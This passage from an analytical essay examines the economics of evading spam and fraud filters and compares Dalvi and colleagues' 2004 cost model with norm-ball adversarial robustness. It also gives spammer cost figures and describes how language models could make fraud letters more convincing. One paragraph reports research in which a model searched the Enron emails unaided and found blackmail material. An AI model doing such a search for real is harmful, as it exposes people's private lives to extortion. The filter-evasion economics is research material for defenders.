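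The price also looks too high if it represents the spammer's effort. If a delivered message is one that a mail server has accepted, the spammer's half of the revenue from the Storm campaign was about $16.50 per million delivered messages. The model's price for an added word is a twentieth of that, or about 83 cents per million. For ten million accepted copies of one template, the word would cost more than $8, although the spammer adds it only once.

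Maintaining sender reputation probably cost spammers more than changing the wording of their messages, and a fixed price per message does not capture that cost. Blacklists identified 46% of Cutwail's machines within three hours of their coming online and 75% within six. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that its operators paid $1,500 to $15,000 on a recurring basis to maintain about 121,000 active machines a day. Machines not yet on a blacklist sold for more. A machine's reputation also depends on everything it has sent, so each message makes the machine less useful for sending later ones.

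Accounts on social networks have the same kind of cost. Researchers bought 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants for about $5,000, or roughly 4 cents each. Working with Twitter, they then built a classifier that identified millions more. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they arrived, but the merchants did not change their prices, so a working account cost about 42 cents. Two weeks later, only half were suspended on arrival, and a working account cost about 8 cents. The better classifier raised the attacker's cost, which the 2004 model treats as fixed, but the merchants then undid most of the increase.

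### Whether spammers look for the cheapest disguise

The spammer in the 2004 paper calculates the best disguise for each message. Cutwail's customers instead wrote one template for a campaign, and each infected computer filled in details such as names to make every copy different. The control server automatically checked each new template with SpamAssassin, a free filter, and the customer could revise the text until it passed.

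This resembles the trial-and-error search that Lowd and Meek analysed, but each test costs almost nothing because the spammer doesn't have to send any email. SpamAssassin is only a stand-in, so a template that passes it may still fail at Gmail. The spammer may not find out, since a provider can accept a message and file it as junk. The records contain no sign that customers kept looking for a less costly change once a template had passed.

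Many customers could have gained more by fixing other problems. According to the servers' records, which began in June 2009, mail servers accepted only 30.3% of about 1.7 trillion attempted messages. Invalid addresses caused 53.3% of the failures and blacklisting of the sender 16.9%. Only 3.5% of mail servers reported that they had recognised the content as spam, though this figure excludes filters that work silently. Storm's operators were also wasteful, sending 348 million messages to 214 million different addresses in their pharmacy campaign.

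The customer who controlled the most Cutwail servers seems to have used the default address lists and split the work so finely that most machines stood idle. Each active machine sent an average of 2,571 messages a day. Another customer, with a single server, sent 341,980 a day from each machine, 133 times as many.

The evidence supports a weak version of the assumption. Spammers responded to costs, kept detailed statistics and abandoned methods that stopped working, but they did not solve the optimisation problem in the 2004 paper, and many were bad at much simpler ones. The assumption is more reasonable for the small group that earned most of the money. McCoy and colleagues found that affiliates who joined before 2008 brought in 54% of SpamIt's revenue up to April 2010, which suggests that experience helped.

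Phishers also seem to prefer simple methods. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked at phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector. They found simple alterations to the images, such as blurred or cropped logos, rather than changes calculated from the detector's model. Choosing simple methods can be rational, as Merkle and colleagues found in their game.

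### When a suspicious letter earns more

Some fraudsters do not try to look trustworthy. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that an implausible letter can be profitable. Sending it costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence that takes up the fraudster's time. A far-fetched story puts off sceptical readers at the start and leaves the few who are likely to pay.

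Suppose that each reply takes work worth $20, and each victim pays $2,000. The figures in this example are invented.

| Letter | Replies | Victims | Income | Work | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 8 | $16,000 | $20,000 | −$4,000 |
| Implausible | 100 | 6 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

The plausible letter finds more victims but still loses money. Words such as "Nigeria" and "Lagos" are warning signs to both filters and sceptical readers. Removing them would help the letter get past the filter, but it would also attract 900 replies, almost none of which would lead to a payment.

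The 2004 model can account for this if W includes the cost of useless replies. Removing "Nigeria" then has a high cost, even though typing a different country takes no effort and the new version may fool more people. However, the cost now depends on who replies and has little to do with how much the text has changed.

### What language models change

A language model can reduce the cost of writing messages and answering replies. If it handles each reply in the last table for $1 instead of $20, the plausible letter earns $16,000 − $1,000 = $15,000 and the implausible one earns $12,000 − $100 = $11,900, so the fraudster should now choose the plausible letter. Herley's argument depends on the cost of human attention, so automation can reverse its conclusion. The letters would then lose some of the words that have made them easy for a filter to recognise.

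The effect on mass advertising is less obvious. In the Storm campaign, a spammer who kept half the revenue would have earned less than 0.0004 cents per message. To be profitable, having a model write each message individually would have to cost less than that or bring in many more buyers. At a cost of 1 cent per message and a commission of $50, the spammer needs one sale per 5,000 messages to cover the writing alone, while Storm made one sale per 12.4 million. Rewriting a template a few hundred times costs far less.

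Writing each message individually makes more sense when the gain is large. A fraudster who takes $2,000 from each victim can pay 1 cent per message and cover the cost of the writing with one victim per 200,000 messages. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Unlock New Paths to Monetizing Exploits* that language models will change the economics of cyberattacks by making it practical to tailor an attack to each person. In one of their tests, a model searched the Enron emails without human help and found private information suitable for blackmail, including an executive's affair with a colleague. They considered some of their attacks still too expensive for wide use in 2025, but expected the incentive to use them to grow as models became cheaper.

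Tailoring lowers the cost of a disguise, and it can raise the gain if the attacker learns what a particular victim would pay for. It may also remove the conflict between evading the filter and persuading the reader, because a message about the recipient's own work can resemble legitimate mail and still serve the fraud. The 2004 model relies on that conflict to keep W above zero. The attacker's other costs change much less, because the attacker still needs addresses, machines or accounts with a good reputation, and a way to collect the money.

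## Whether a norm ball is a special case of the cost model

Most later research on robust classifiers assumes that changing an input costs the attacker nothing. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found the same rules in well over fifty papers: the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by up to ε in some Lp norm, and wins if the classifier gets the result wrong. Earlier work on evasion had looked for the lowest-cost attack. According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers largely replaced this approach with norms after discovering that slightly altered pictures can fool image classifiers.

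These rules look like the 2004 game without the costs, which suggests that the norm ball is a degenerate special case. This is true only if some feature-change cost W and some gain ΔU_A make the affordable set equal to the ball. Two kinds of cost do this, each for some of the norms. The reductions below follow from Dalvi and colleagues' definitions but are not in their paper, which does not discuss norm balls.

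### Free changes up to a limit

Suppose W(x, x′) is zero when x′ lies within ε of x and infinite otherwise. Any gain above zero covers a cost of zero, and no gain covers an infinite one, so the affordable set is exactly the ball. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, start from a general game in which the attacker's payoff is the classifier's loss minus the cost of altering the data. With the zero-or-infinite cost, their game reduces to ordinary adversarial training, in which the defender looks for the classifier f that minimises

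the average over all (x, y) of the largest loss(f(x′), y) for any x′ in the ball around x

Their cost applies to whole inputs, whereas the 2004 cost is a sum over features, which rules out most norm balls. If two single-feature changes are each free, their costs add to zero, so making both is free as well. With two features and ε = 1, raising either feature by 1 stays within the L1 and L2 balls, so each change must be free. Making both must then be free too, but the change (1, 1) has an L1 norm of 2 and an L2 norm of 1.41, so it lies outside both balls. Only its L∞ norm is still 1. The L0 ball fails in the same way, because an attacker who can change any one feature for free can change all of them for free.

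If costs add up, free changes therefore produce the L∞ ball and none of the other three.

### Prices that grow with distance

The other balls need a price for each change. Let changing feature i cost |x_i′ − x_i|^p, and let every input have the same gain. The total cost is then the Lp norm of the change raised to the power p, and the attacker can afford x′ if

‖x′ − x‖_p < ΔU_A^(1/p)

This is an Lp ball whose radius depends on the gain. The strict inequality excludes the boundary, which an attacker willing to break even can also reach. A price of 1 for each changed feature, whatever the size of the change, gives the L0 ball. The earlier change (3, −4, 0) costs 2 at that price, 7 if the price equals the size of each feature's change, and 25 if it equals the square of that size. An attacker with a gain of 20 would profit from the change under the first two pricing rules but not the third.

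| Price of changing a feature by δ | Affordable set | Radius if the gain is 25 | Radius if the gain is 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever the size | L0 ball | 25 | 2,500 |
| 1 per unit | L1 ball | 25 | 2,500 |
| δ² | L2 ball | 5 | 50 |
| 0 up to ε, infinite beyond | L∞ ball | ε | ε |

The L∞ ball is the limit of the other Lp balls. Suppose the gain is 1 and changing a feature by δ costs (|δ|/ε)^p. A change of ε/2 costs 0.25 when p is 2 and about a millionth when p is 20, while a change of 2ε costs 4 and about a million, respectively. As p grows, the cost approaches zero for changes smaller than ε and infinity for larger ones. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) uses the same limit for the distance d between whole inputs, and treats (d/ε)^p as a smoother substitute for the zero-or-infinite cost.

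Researchers used norms as prices before the norm ball became standard. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended Lowd and Meek's weighted cost from the L1 norm to other norms:

A(x) = (Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|^p)^(1/p)

As before, xᵃ is the input the attacker would most like to send, and cᵢ is the weight of feature i. An infinite weight means the attacker can't change the feature. Nelson and colleagues thought weighted L1 costs suited many real attacks, because the cost depends on how far each feature changes and attackers care about some features more than others.

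Nelson and colleagues use "cost ball" to mean the set of all inputs that cost at most C. If the filter blocks every input in the ball, the lowest-cost disguise costs more than C; otherwise it costs at most C. The attacker narrows the range by trying values of C in between. The attacker is therefore trying to find the radius, whereas in the later rules it is set in advance. Nelson and colleagues proved that for L1 costs this search needs only a polynomial number of test messages, provided that either the blocked inputs or the accepted ones form a convex set (one without dents or holes). For many other Lp costs, the number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

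Current research on strategic classification still restricts people to moves below a cost limit. In *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025), people move to the least costly point that the classifier accepts if the move costs less than 1. If moving costs c per unit of distance, they can move any distance below 1/c.

### Which balls the 2004 filter can handle

The spammer's best response works with any of these costs. The adversary-aware filter also needs the semi-metric assumption, under which every change costs something and going through an intermediate value never costs less than changing directly.

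| Affordable set | Every change costs something | A detour never saves money |
|---|---|---|
| L0 ball | Yes | Yes |
| L1 ball | Yes | Yes |
| L2 ball | Yes | No |
| L∞ ball from free changes | No | No |

If a change costs the square of its size, raising a feature by 2 costs 4 in one step but only 2 in two steps of 1. If changes up to ε are free and larger ones are impossible, two steps of ε can reach a point that can't be reached directly. Features that only record whether a word is present are an exception for every finite p, because the only possible change has size 1 and costs 1.

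For example, suppose a message contains neither of two words, the spammer can add each word up to twice, every copy lowers the log odds by 1, and the gap is 2. Adding δ copies costs 0.9δ² for the first word and δ² for the second. One copy of each therefore costs 1.9, two copies of the first cost 3.6, and two copies of the second cost 4. If the gain is 3, the spammer adds one copy of each.

The filter then checks whether the spammer added the second word. It removes that word, leaving one copy of the first word and a gap of 1, and predicts how a spammer would change that message. Another copy of the first word costs 0.9 and a copy of the second costs 1, so the predicted response is a message with two copies of the first word. This differs from the message that arrived, so the filter rules out the addition and drops the true original from its sum.

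Papers still commonly assume that the cost satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that changing an input in several steps never costs less than changing it directly. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) lists this among the natural properties of a cost. The squared distance that Brückner and Scheffer used in their leader-follower game violates it.

### The 2004 scenarios as parts of balls

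In all three spam scenarios of 2004, the messages a spammer can reach form part of a norm ball. If each added word costs 1 and the gain is 20, they form part of an L0 ball. If words are priced by length, they form part of a weighted L1 ball. If the spammer replaces words with synonyms, they form part of an L0 ball over the positions in the text. Gilmer and colleagues also describe the 2004 attacker as limited by an L0 norm, but they exempt the 2004 paper from their criticism because it gives a realistic reason for the limit.

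The spammer can reach only part of a norm ball because some changes have infinite cost. Suppose a filter looks for 1,000 words and a message contains 50 of them. There are 1,000 messages at an L0 distance of 1, but only 950 of them result from adding a word. The other 50 result from deleting a word of the sales pitch, which the spammer cannot do. A norm ball cannot represent this difference between adding and deleting, because the distance from x to x′ always equals the distance from x′ to x.

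### The equilibrium theorem of 2004

Dalvi and colleagues consider a special cost model that is very close to a norm ball. For any pair of inputs x and x′, the attacker either can change x to x′ at a cost of 1 or cannot make the change at all. Theorem 2.1 states that the game under this model always has a Nash equilibrium, which an algorithm can find in time polynomial in the number of possible inputs. The paper omits the proof for lack of space.

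Any norm ball fits this model once the features are rounded to a grid, which makes the number of possible inputs finite. Changing x to any x′ inside the ball costs 1, every other change is impossible, and the gain is more than 1. The cost is assigned to whole inputs, so the objection to adding up free changes does not apply, and L1 and L2 balls fit as well as L∞ balls. A norm-ball game in which only malicious inputs can be changed therefore has an equilibrium.

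The theorem doesn't give a practical way to find it, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features and both players would have to know the probability of every input.

A price of 1 gives the attacker a reason to leave an input alone if the classifier already accepts it or would reject everything in the ball. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) uses the same rule without specifying a price. A graph links each input to the versions its owner could present instead. The owner switches versions only if that turns a rejection into an acceptance, and may have several equally good versions to choose from.

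### Legitimate mail that attacks the filter

In the model so far, only spammers change their inputs, whereas in the usual norm-ball game the attacker can also alter innocent ones. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues worked out how this game relates to one with costs. In their model, each input x has its own preference r. Its owner gains r if the classifier accepts the input and incurs a cost c(z; x) for presenting x as z. A negative r means the owner prefers to be rejected.

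If r is 1 for everybody, the model gives the kind of strategic classification that Hardt and colleagues studied. If r is 1 for everyone who deserves rejection and −1 for everyone who deserves acceptance, it gives the norm-ball game, with a ball of radius 1 measured by the cost. Sundaram and colleagues assume that someone who would be equally well off with either of two responses chooses the one that is worse for the classifier, so the ball includes its boundary.

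This makes the norm-ball game a special case of a game with costs, but it differs from the 2004 game, where senders of legitimate mail have no preference and change nothing. The difference can determine whether a good filter exists. Suppose a filter uses a single score, legitimate messages score at most 2, spam scores at least 5, and an attacker can move a score by up to 2. If only spam moves, it still scores at least 3, and a threshold of 2.5 separates the two classes perfectly. If legitimate messages also move, they can reach 4, and no threshold classifies everything correctly. A researcher who tested this filter under the usual rules, which let both classes move, would report errors that no spammer could cause.

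In the norm-ball game, every error also counts as a gain for the attacker. With two classes, this is the same difference as before, because the only possible error on a legitimate message is to block it. With more classes, the game also counts errors that the attacker may not want as gains. Ehrenberg and colleagues showed that adversarial training amounts to preparing for the worst possible table of gains.

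If the spammer can see the filter, guarding against the whole ball and guarding against the lowest-cost disguise lead to the same number of missed spam messages. In both cases, a message gets through if the filter accepts at least one version of it inside the ball. The 2004 filter has an easier task only because the defender moves last. It has to recognise just the one disguise that works best against the earlier filter, not every version in the ball.

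### Attackers with no reason to choose

The 2004 filter loses this advantage if changes are free. Suppose a spammer can add any of 20 equally strong words and needs at least two of them to get a message delivered. If words are free, 1,048,555 combinations work, and the spammer has no reason to prefer any of them. The filter's formula depends on which messages the spammer would have changed into the one that arrived, and the model no longer determines this. If each word costs 1, only the 190 pairs are optimal. These pairs are still tied, but small differences in price between the words would break the ties.

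When changes are free, the spammer also has no reason to leave a message alone. The filter's owner therefore can't predict whether a message that the earlier filter would have delivered anyway will arrive unaltered. The owner could assign a probability to each possible response, as Naveiro and colleagues do, but couldn't derive those probabilities from the costs.

Kim and Kwon call the zero-or-infinite cost "too singular" for the statistical theory they want, and give an example with three classes, each a single point, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The attacker can move each point by an L1 distance of up to 1. The only optimal attack moves all three to (0, 0), where even the best classifier is wrong two times out of three. If the third point starts further left, however slightly, it can no longer meet the others. The classifier can then always recognise the third class, and the overall error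 falls to one in three. The first two points can still meet anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the attacker now has infinitely many optimal attacks.

Kim and Kwon restore a single optimal attack by using strictly convex costs, under which each further unit of change costs more than the last. They also require each class to be spread smoothly over a connected region. But every such cost violates the 2004 semi-metric assumption. If h(δ) is the cost of a change and h(0) = 0, strict convexity implies h(δ) < ½h(2δ), so two steps of δ cost less than one step of 2δ. The 2004 filter's search therefore cannot handle the costs that guarantee one optimal attack in their theory.

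### How far the ball is degenerate

The ball with free changes is a degenerate case of the cost model, in the mathematical sense that something that normally varies has collapsed, as when a circle has a radius of zero and is just a point. Every change inside the ball has a price of zero, so the spammer no longer has a cheapest disguise, and the affordable set is the same for a gain of 20 as for one of 2,000. Balls that come from prices are not degenerate. The L0 and L1 balls are affordable sets of ordinary 2004 games, with a cheapest disguise and a radius that depends on the gain.

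Norm-ball research usually gives no economic reason for the radius ε. Gilmer and colleagues, one of whom helped introduce this measure, explain that it let researchers test a classifier on new pictures without having to label them, because a small enough change to a picture of a dog leaves it a picture of a dog. The researchers intended this as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would work elsewhere. The radius was a distance within which the right answer stays the same, and nobody had worked out whether an attacker could afford to go further.

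Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom face such a limit. They distinguish five sets of rules:

| What the attacker may submit | Who chooses the starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A version nobody can tell from the original | Chance | They found none |
| Any version that keeps the content | Chance | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed off a screen |
| Anything that does not look or sound suspicious | The attacker | An innocuous recording that gives orders to a voice assistant |
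| Anything that carries the necessary content | The attacker | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition |

A spammer can write a message from scratch rather than alter an existing one, so a filter can do well in tests that start from a given message and still let the spammer through. Suppose 5% of sales pitches have a version within the ball that the filter accepts. The filter then resists 95% of attacks that start from a random pitch, but a spammer who draws 50 pitches at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works.

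The 2004 game has the same weakness, since it draws each spam message at random from a fixed distribution. The weakness is easier to fix in the game, because Lowd and Meek already measure cost from the message the spammer would most like to send. The usual norm-ball rules don't measure which starting points the attacker would prefer.

Large changes can also be easy to make. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a crash can knock over a stop sign, which takes less effort than designing stickers that fool a car's camera. They also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. When they changed only the background of each picture, by as much as they liked, and left the digit legible, the classifier got every picture wrong.

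The same problem arises with the thief who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000, an example from Kireev and colleagues. A ball of radius $50 around the original amount excludes this attack, although the attack is more profitable than those inside the ball. A radius of $1,800 is large enough to include it, but the ball then also includes negative payments. The 2004 model can't handle this attack without adjustment either.

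### When a ball still gives a sound guarantee

Kireev and colleagues note that a defender doesn't need the attacker's exact costs, only a lower bound on them. If the assumed price of every change is no higher than its true price, everything the attacker can afford at the true prices is also affordable at the assumed prices. A classifier that gives the right answer for everything affordable at the assumed prices therefore withstands every profitable attack. Giving the right answer throughout a norm ball provides the same guarantee if the ball contains the affordable set.

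Suppose changing one feature costs 1 per unit, changing another costs 4 per unit, and the attacker gains 8 and is willing to break even. The affordable set is |δ₁| + 4|δ₂| ≤ 8, a diamond that extends 8 units in either direction along the first feature and 2 along the second. The table compares it with some sets that a defender might defend against instead. The last two columns show whether each set includes a change of 6 in the first feature, which earns a profit of 2, and a change of 3 in the second, which loses 4.

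| Set | Area | Contains the affordable set | Profitable change (6, 0) | Unprofitable change (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable set (weighted L1 ball) | 32 | Yes | Inside | Outside |
| Weighted L∞ ball, limits of 8 and 2 | 64 | Yes | Inside | Outside |
| L1 ball, radius 8 | 128 | Yes | Inside | Inside |
| L2 ball, radius 8 | 201 | Yes | Inside | Inside |
| L∞ ball, radius 8 | 256 | Yes | Inside | Inside |
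| L2 ball, radius 4 | 50 | No | Outside | Inside |

The balls with a radius of 8 are safe but cover more than they need to. The L2 ball with a radius of 4 also covers a larger area than the affordable set, yet it misses a profitable attack.

The waste grows quickly with the number of features. If ten features each cost 1 per unit, the affordable set is an L1 ball, and the smallest L∞ ball that contains it has 10!, or about 3.6 million, times its volume. A change at a corner of that L∞ ball costs ten times the gain. Shrinking the L∞ ball to fit inside the L1 ball leaves out changes that the attacker can afford. For D features, Nelson and colleagues give 1/D as the radius of the largest L∞ ball that fits inside an L1 ball of radius 1. With ten features, a defender who guards only that ball covers a tenth of the largest change the attacker could afford to make to any single feature.

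Weighted L1 balls avoid much of this waste and make training practical. Adversarial training has to move each altered example back to the nearest point in the permitted set, and fast methods for this already exist for weighted L1 balls. Kireev and colleagues build a weighted L1 ball that contains the true affordable set by pricing every change to a categorical feature at the cheapest change available. If changing a payment card to one of three other types costs $2, $5 or $9, the simulated attacker pays $2 for any of them. For numerical features, they allow an increase and a decrease to have different prices, which an ordinary norm ball does not.

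Using the same cost function for every input also makes learning easier. Sundaram and colleagues studied linear classifiers with d features, using a standard measure of how much training data a learner needs. If the cost of a change is a norm and doesn't depend on the starting point, this measure is at most d + 1, even when gains differ between inputs and so give each input its own radius. If the cost can vary with the starting point, the measure can be infinite with only two features.

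The guarantee fails if the defender sets the radius for too small a gain. In the two-feature example, an attacker who gains 12 can change the first feature by 12 without the cost exceeding the gain, and that change is outside every set in the table. A defender who uses the same radius for all inputs must set it for the largest gain.

A norm ball also fails if the defender assigns a cost to changes that are free for the spammer. Under Li and Vorobeychik's cost, a spammer can replace 15 words with equivalent ones at no cost, which changes 30 features and puts the message outside an L0 ball of radius 20. Nelson and colleagues note that a feature with a weight of zero makes the cost ball unbounded. If that feature can take any value, no L1, L2 or L∞ ball can contain every message within the spammer's cost limit.
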